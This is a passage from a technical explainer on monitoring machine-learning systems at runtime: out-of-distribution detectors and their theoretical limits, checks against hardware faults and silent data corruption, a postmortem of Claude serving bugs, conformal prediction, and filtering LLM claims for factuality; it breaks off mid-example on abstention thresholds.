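Boxes can also raise more false alarms as the number of units grows, because a single activation outside its range triggers an alarm. If each of 84 units independently left its range on 0.1% of ordinary images, about 8% of those images would trigger a false alarm. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the number of units outside their ranges passes a threshold.

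Guérin and colleagues tested a simple box monitor on 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar data. On average, it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of its alarms were for real errors. The monitor was built using all the training images, including those the network got wrong. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were for real errors. One of the networks had misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but even a few outliers can make a box much larger.

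### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

All these methods make an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get as close as desired to the best available detector, given enough examples. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. If all possible combinations are under consideration, no algorithm can succeed, except in trivial cases.

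One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar images can look alike. Suppose 1% of familiar images are dark blurs, and so are 3% of unfamiliar ones. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, 0.9% of all images are familiar blurs and 0.3% are unfamiliar blurs, so the detector should accept blurs. If half of all images are unfamiliar, the figures are 0.5% and 1.5%, so the detector should reject them. The training data contains no unfamiliar images, so an algorithm can't learn from it how common they will be. It would produce the same detector in both situations, and that detector would make the wrong decision about blurs in one of them.

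Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable, because unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the training examples. Fang and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before it. For these networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is, a large enough network can succeed. SMIRK's camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for this result to help in practice.

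Other assumptions are more useful:

- If every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones, and the inputs lie in a bounded region, a method that compares each input with its nearest training examples can learn to detect them.
- If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, as when engineers work with fixed datasets, and the inputs are again bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single detector must be nearly the best available both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it.
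- If some available detector makes no errors at all, detection is learnable under further limits on the detector's capacity and on how the data is spread out.

The fixed distance is plausible when the training set contains animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar images show house numbers, but much less so when a pedestrian detector receives an image of a shop-window dummy. Fang and colleagues leave open when such close cases are learnable, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

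Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors, and again prove several impossibility results. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also consider a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this standard, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how many examples are enough.

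### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every error. Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong outputs, and that unfamiliarity is only a substitute for this. The two differ in half of the possible cases, shown here for a pedestrian detector and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
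|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Adult in daylight, detected: no alarm, as intended | Adult in daylight, missed: no alarm, and the error gets through |
| Unfamiliar input | Adult in heavy snow, detected: needless alarm | Person in a carnival costume, missed: useful alarm |

It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. Brightening CIFAR-10 images in steps lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. If the first step counts as unfamiliar, a detector should flag every image in it, even though the network still classifies 80% of them correctly. Correctness is much more clearly defined, at least for images with reliable labels.

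To measure the consequences, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images from the labels marking each test image as familiar or unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images showed things the network had not been trained to recognise, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. When they were altered or attacked versions of familiar images, the detector missed more errors, and many of its alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

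The figure for novelties depends heavily on how many the test contains. The CIFAR-10 network in the brightness example got about 6.3% of ordinary images wrong. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 novelties, a perfect detector would catch all 10,000 errors on the novelties and miss 630 on the familiar images, about 6% of the total. If a test of 10,000 images contained only 100 novelties, the network would make about 624 errors on familiar images, and the same detector would miss 86% of all errors.

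Which monitor looked best also depended on what it was meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar inputs. A buyer who relied on the usual benchmarks could therefore pick the wrong monitor.

The title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) states a broader objection. One reason to take it seriously is that a classifier learns hidden states that serve its own task. A network trained to tell pedestrians from empty road may respond mainly to upright shapes, so a statue could produce the same activations as a person. A check based on distances or boxes at that layer could not then tell the two apart, however different they look to a human.

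Parts of this criticism have good answers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, instead defines the inputs to detect as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Heavy snow would then count only if the detector fails in snow or its designers have decided it should not operate there. This definition removes many of the needless alarms in the table, but it does not help with errors on familiar inputs, and it depends on the model and on a decision by its designers.

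A stronger reply is that engineers have no estimate of the error rate on inputs unlike the test set. By testing on labelled images before deployment, they can estimate the error rate on familiar inputs and decide whether it is acceptable. An alarm for a pedestrian in snow may be needless in hindsight, but it correctly warns that this estimate may not apply. On this view, the monitor checks whether the conditions behind the safety case still hold, and detecting errors within those conditions requires another method, such as a trained probe or an uncertainty score.

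Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring how many wrong answers a monitor stops. They also recommend including unfamiliar inputs in the test, which studies of error detection rarely do. The existing methods would still be useful, since most can detect errors without modification, and most of the usual datasets already have the labels needed to score them as error detectors.

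## Detecting hardware and software faults in a running model

A model can fail on a familiar input if the machine running it computes the wrong numbers. A memory error in a single weight made the toy pedestrian detector miss a person. Chips can also add or multiply incorrectly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In software, the compiler that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip may make a mistake, or a request may go to a server with the wrong settings.

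Such hardware faults are rare on any one chip, but large models run on thousands. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from developers. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

### What one flipped bit can do

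Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. The number 0.2 is roughly 1.6 × 2⁻³, and flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200000003 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.199999988 |
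| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

The highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so 2⁻³ becomes 2¹²⁵.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded this same jump from 0.2 in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, where they deliberately flipped bits in six small language models. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, while flipping the lower mantissa bits did so in under 1%. When they flipped one bit at a random position, 21.7% of runs either crashed or produced a different output.

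A fault can change a model's output without making the answer wrong. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one fault per question into three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on 13 tasks fell by at most about five percentage points, because later layers shrink most errors. Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage, since little computation remained to correct them. The damage also depended on which bit was flipped. On one set of yes/no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit cut a model's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips in other positions left it above 80%.

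Real defects may cause errors quite different from single random bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result. Exponent bits flipped least often, and fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit. Experiments that flip one random bit model momentary faults, such as those from radiation, and are a poor guide to worn or badly made chips.

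### Clipping activations to their usual range

Enormous values are easy to recognise, because ordinary activations stay within a limited range. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, use this in a method called Ranger:

1. Run about a fifth of the training data through the finished network and record the range of activations in each layer.
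2. In use, replace any activation outside its layer's range with the nearest limit.
3. Apply the same limits to steps that only select, average or rearrange those activations.

The third step stops errors that arise between layers. In one of the paper's examples, a fault turns 2 into 1,026 just after a layer with a limit of 10. The next layer has a limit of 1,000, so without the third step it would only reduce the value to 1,000.

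Ranger uses the same information as the activation boxes that detect unfamiliar inputs, but it clips out-of-range activations instead of raising an alarm. Clipping can't restore the correct value, so Ranger relies on the network to tolerate the smaller error that remains. In one test, a fault changed a predicted steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With clipping, the network predicted 156.91 degrees.

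In six image classifiers, clipping cut the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two steering networks, the share of faults that caused large deviations fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one and from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. Clipping added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy. In one classifier, only five of 50,000 new images produced a value beyond the clipping limits.

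These results come from single-bit flips in image networks, and Chen and colleagues left out faults in the final layer, where clipping doesn't help. Clipping also can't repair a value that a defect has set to zero if zero lies within the normal range. In language models, a few activations are very large in normal operation, so the limits would have to be wide enough to allow them, which would also let through larger errors.

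### Checking a multiplication with sums

Checksums can detect errors that stay within the normal range. They suit language models because most of the computation consists of matrix multiplication, which a chip can check without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies activations *A* by weights *B*:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

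Adding the rows of *A* gives (4, 6). Multiplying this by *B* gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72). The rows of *C* must add up to the same two numbers, and they do.

If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the columns of *C* add up to 62 and 80, so the second column is too high by 8. The row sums show which row is wrong. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these gives the correct row sums of *C*, 41 and 93. The first row of *C* now adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the error is in the first row and second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

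For two matrices with *n* rows and columns, the full product takes *n*³ multiplications and the column check only *n*². In general, the check computes

*R* = **1**ᵀ*C* − (**1**ᵀ*A*)*B*

where **1** is a column of ones, and *R* should be zero.

A passed checksum is evidence that the chip multiplied these two matrices correctly, but the model's answer can be wrong. If training gave the pedestrian detector weights that make it miss children, every checksum will still pass.

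The column check also misses memory faults that alter the weights before the multiplication. If the 6 in *B* has already become −6, both sides of the check on the second column come to 24. Engineers can catch this by computing the row sums of *B* when they load the model and keeping them for later checks.

### Rounding and the alarm threshold

On a real chip, rounding makes *R* slightly different from zero even when nothing is wrong, so the check needs a threshold. The classical formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's rounding error, and it is valid only if this product is at most 0.01. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven mantissa bits. For sums of 4,096 terms in this format, the product is about 32, so the formula gives no usable threshold.

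In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the rounding differences in about 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one type of GPU. From these he extrapolated a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. At that threshold, the check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, but none of the 600 samples with flips in the three lowest mantissa bits. Lowering the threshold to catch those would cause more false alarms.

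He also found a bug in his own analysis that would be easy to repeat in a real monitor. Some flips made the checksum infinite or undefined, and the check for whether the difference exceeded the threshold then returned false, so the code counted some of the most obvious failures as passes.

The checks take more time than the number of multiplications suggests, partly because the chip has to move extra data. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 6% to 13% in language models (*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, 2026). They also tested a check with less overhead, which uses the fact that no entry of *C* can be larger than the length of its row in *A* times the length of its column in *B*. In the example, these lengths are 2.24 and 10 for the first row and second column, so the limit is 22.4. The check would catch the faulty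 value 30 but miss a faulty value of 10, which is below the limit.

This check slowed the models by less than 5% and retained 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults in four ordinary language models. It retained only 55% for the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the small unit that selects which parts of the model process each token. Small errors in the router can send a token to the wrong part. Neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs.

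Engineers can also save computation by protecting only the most sensitive layers. Huang and colleagues applied checksums to layers that shorten a vector or keep its length, where errors do more damage than in layers that lengthen it. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix multiplication. Attention needs a different design because ordinary checksums don't extend across the softmax between its two multiplications. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes hardware that covers the whole attention computation with one check, using 5.3% more chip area and less than 1.9% more energy.

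### Tests on faulty machines

Checksums did much worse on machines with real defects. Ma and colleagues trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. They ran checksums during training, using 32-bit numbers so that the classical threshold was valid. The checks raised frequent alarms on only one machine. The errors may have been too small to pass the threshold or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Checking may also have changed the load on the chips and made the faults rarer.

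Most of the machines still produced usable models, but on one, a model trained to answer questions about everyday situations ended with an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% on a healthy machine. Its training loss had jumped near the end. On other machines, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted away from the correct ones, so watching the loss is not enough to detect these faults.

Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating computations may be the best way to detect such errors reliably, and suggest using an extra machine to repeat part of each training step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) reduce the extra computation by repeating only the latest training step, and only when its update to the weights looks suspicious. This limited the damage from injected faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

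### Three bugs in serving Claude

A service can also give bad answers even when every chip works. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the software that runs the model for users.

Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others.

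The second was a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third bug affected the choice of the next token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, which could produce different results for which token was most probable. As a result, the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had worked around this since December 2024. In late August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The fault also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic does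 not report what share of requests the second and third bugs affected.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the scores were noisy. A bug that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 points on a 500-question test with a score of 80%. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

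Checksums on matrix multiplication would not have caught the misrouted requests, because the servers multiplied correctly with the wrong configuration. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Another option is to compare a server's results with those of a trusted implementation. This kind of comparison did reveal the compiler bug, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

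### Harmless differences between runs

Such comparisons are difficult because two correct runs rarely produce identical numbers. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips often add in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same request can give slightly different activations depending on what other users send at the same time.

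These differences matter for probes because engineers usually train a probe with one batch size and number format and use it with others. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, and compared each probe's classifications of the same texts across runs with different batch sizes and formats.

When the probes read the prompt, which was identical in both runs, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they read the 20th token that the model generated, 2.8% changed. Separating the cases by whether the generated text was the same shows why:

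| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% |
| 20th generated token, same tokens in both runs | 0.15% |
| 20th generated token, different tokens | 12.9% |

So the probes themselves were stable, and most of the changes came from reading different text. A tiny rounding difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and every later token depends on that choice. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size led to different tokens in 25% of cases by the 20th token, even though the model always picked the most probable token.

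Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. Khatri's tasks were fairly easy and his batches held at most 16 texts. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they have to work at very low false positive rates on harder cases.

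For the same reason, a difference between two generated answers is weak evidence of a fault. Engineers can instead give both systems the same fixed text and check whether the logits agree within a tolerance, but this can miss faults whose effects are smaller than the tolerance. Exact comparison needs tighter control of the arithmetic. In Khatri's tests with 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of the generated tokens compared and none of 201,960 probe verdicts. Ma and colleagues fixed the order of operations, which made all their healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference on a suspect machine had to come from a fault.

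## Prediction sets and thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An uncertainty threshold that worked well on test data may not work as well on new cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true answer at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 90%, called the coverage.

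### From a score to a set of answers

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose an error allowance α, compute *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and take the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold.
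4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8 for the pedestrian detector. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 gets a set containing only "pedestrian". An image with 0.7 and 0.3 gets both answers, so the car can't rule out either.

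When the model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error. If the 90th smallest error in estimated distance is 3 metres, an estimate of 40 metres becomes a range of 37 to 43 metres.

If the calibration set is too small, the method has to include every possible answer. With eight cases and a 10% allowance, for example, *k* is 9, but there are only eight scores. A 10% allowance requires at least nine calibration cases, and a 1% allowance requires at least 99.

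### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but camera frames recorded during a drive at dusk are not, because the later frames are darker.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof based on ranks. Adding the score that the new case's true answer would get to the 99 calibration scores makes 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is among the lowest 90, which has probability 90/100. In general the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

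The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the score is poorly chosen. A detector with random scores would still reach 90% coverage, but mostly by including both answers in its sets. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence of a good model, and engineers judge the score by how small the sets are.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. One team's threshold may cover 87% of new cases and another's 93%, and neither team can tell which it has without more labelled data.

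### Groups that the average hides

Suppose 1,000 new images show 950 adults and 50 children, and the prediction sets contain the true answer for 890 of the adults and 10 of the children. The total is 900, which meets the 90% guarantee, but coverage is 94% for adults and 20% for children.

Marginal coverage is averaged over all inputs, while conditional coverage would require 90% coverage for each input. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain the difference using the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but might be wrong for every patient under 25.

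Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee exact conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, who proved it for numerical predictions. A finite sample can't rule out a sudden change in behaviour at the new input, so a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce ranges with infinite average length at almost every input that never occurs twice.

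Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. But ranges with 99.5% coverage can be extremely wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better.

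A guarantee is still possible for groups chosen in advance. With 99 calibration images of children, for example, the rank argument applies to children separately. This requires labelled data for every group, and the system must recognise which group a new case belongs to. Night driving is easy to recognise, but it is hard to assign an image to the group of children when the detector hasn't found the child.

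### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and coverage can then fall without warning. Tibshirani and colleagues measured this on 1,503 recordings of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 90.2% on ordinary test data. When they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, the average fell to 82.2%.

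Their remedy is to weight the calibration cases. For each input *x*, the weight *w*(*x*) is how common *x* is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration data. If children make up 5% of the calibration images but 20% of the images in use, each child gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each adult 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. Calibration case *i* then counts for a share

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*))

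where *x* is the new input, whose own share counts as an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 1 − α. With weights, coverage on the resampled aerofoil data returned to 90.8%.

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. In practice, engineers must estimate them from unlabelled data. The method also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that each answer is still as likely as before for a given input. It can't help with inputs that could never have occurred in calibration, such as a new kind of vehicle, because no calibration case can represent them.

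Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases. A common formula for this number is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². For 100 calibration images, five of them of children, it gives about 68.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no knowledge of the shift. They adjust the error allowance after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

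This keeps the long-run error rate near the target for any sequence of data. If the allowance falls below zero, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the allowance rises again. Because the allowance stays within fixed limits, its increases after successes and decreases after misses must nearly cancel out over time. With these settings, the average error rate over *T* predictions differs from 10% by at most 181/*T*. This limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

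Gibbs and Candès compared their adaptive method with a fixed allowance in predicting the daily volatility of share prices. The fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance.

Each update requires the true answer, which is available the next day for a share price but seldom for an object that a car has passed. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average miss rate. If the allowed miss rate starts at 10%, a sudden change could cause 23 misses in a row before the prediction sets grow to include every possible answer.

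### Limiting other kinds of error

Coverage treats every miss alike, but some errors are worse than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit *B* and never increases as a setting λ becomes more cautious. If *R*(λ) is the average loss on the *n* calibration cases, engineers choose the least cautious λ for which

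*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule with 99 calibration cases and α = 10% permits nine misses in calibration, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

One of their examples is a network that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the network missed, and the target was 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the average loss on other images was 9.87%. The target is also an average, so a network could meet it while missing one polyp in ten completely, if it marked the others perfectly.

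The method requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and some natural measures break this condition. For example, if an answer contains three true claims and one false one, 25% of its claims are false. Removing a true claim is more cautious but raises the share to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic method can fail by almost any amount for such losses. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which works well only if the loss rarely rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition by showing that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that one extra case barely affects the result.

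### Removing claims from a language model's answer

A set of possible answers is of little use for a biography, which could be worded in countless ways. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) get around this by treating a vaguer answer as a larger set. A model can then make its answer more reliable by making it less specific. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with many exact birthplaces, and "Lincoln was born in the United States" with more.

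Their system has GPT-4 write an answer and split it into claims. It then generates five more answers to the same question and scores each claim by how many of those answers contain it. It removes the claims that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a new text. Calibration finds, for each labelled question, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. The system uses the *k*-th smallest of these thresholds for new questions.

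Suppose an answer has four claims, which appear in five, four, two and one of the extra answers, and only the third is false. The threshold has to be above two to remove the false claim, so it also removes the fourth claim, which is true. A perfect score would allow the threshold to remove only false claims, but any weakness in the score causes true claims to be removed too.

The researchers hand-checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid workers. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without any false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, removing about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

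An answer about the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to his nationality, occupation, region and dates. Even then, a target of 80% allows one answer in five to contain something false. Calibrating on only 25 questions at a time also made the measured share of correct answers vary between random splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Stricter targets remove many more claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions with a target of 90%. Filtering with the score that counts repeated claims kept 24% of the claims, and filtering with a trained combination of four scores kept 39%. They then let the guaranteed level vary between questions so that most answers would keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine,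 a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The guaranteed levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well.

Cherian and colleagues also found the problem of hidden groups in biographies, where reliability under a single threshold varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method adjusts the threshold to the topic, which evened out reliability by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

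### Empty answers

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, show how much this matters for a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. These are the results for the questions from Google searches:

| Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | All questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer |
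|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 43% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 15% |

The last column is the product of the second and fourth. At the 95% target, about 98% of the answers count as factual, but 83% are empty. Of the non-empty answers, 89% are fully supported, which is below the target. This can happen because the guarantee covers all answers together, not the non-empty ones alone.

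Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target makes *k* equal to 30, so the worst question sets the threshold. The losses were smaller on trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept at least one claim at the same target. Rehman and Yeh also had each model judge whether the evidence supported its own claims, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurate those judgments are.

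The guarantee also fails easily when the claims being filtered differ from those used for calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target, most of all in maths, so a developer who changes the model needs to calibrate again. Factuality also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding such claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

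Better scores would reduce the losses, and they don't have to come from larger models. Chen and colleagues found that a small network trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *IntroConformal* (2026) takes scores from a model's hidden states and its own true-or-false judgements. In one of its examples, the filter removed a true statement about a wine glass on a table because it scored 0.927, below the threshold of 0.940.

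### Keeping an argument whole

Deleting individual claims can invalidate a proof, because later steps may depend on them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true. Its method records the dependencies between steps in a graph, and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the correct dependencies may not be available in practice.

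In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) sample 20 complete answers instead of cutting claims. They score each answer by multiplying the confidence scores of its claims, so three claims at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.65. The system picks at random from the answers that score above a calibrated threshold, with a small built-in chance of declining to answer. If no answer passes, it always declines.

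Whole-answer sampling was compared with claim removal on Llama 3.3 70B. In maths, claim removal left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Whole-answer sampling lost fewer solutions, and those it gave were more often complete as the target rose. For biographies, the result depended on how refusals were valued. Whole-answer sampling gave more complete and helpful answers, but when refusals were also counted, the language model used as judge rated the heavily cut texts from claim removal better.

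## Acting on a warning through abstention, fallback controllers and shields

A warning score has no effect until a rule turns it into an action. The simplest action is abstention, which means withholding the answer. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for language models starts from a confidence threshold and sets the penalty for errors to match. An engineer who knows what an error costs can use the same relation in the other direction. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and silence earns nothing, an answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if

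*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The threshold is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and 0.9 when *k* is 9.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time would pass the 0.9 threshold and lose, on average, 9 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 2 points per answer.

In most systems, abstaining is also worth some number of points, *s*, which changes the threshold to (*k* + *s*) / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 9, passing the case to a person or a larger model might be worth a net half point, which raises the threshold to 0.95. Stopping a production line might lose two points (*s* = −2), which lowers it to 0.7.

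Engineers who can't put a price on errors can plot the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. (Researchers often call this share "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.) The invented pedestrian monitor with 1,000 images, 100 of them failures, gives three points on this curve:

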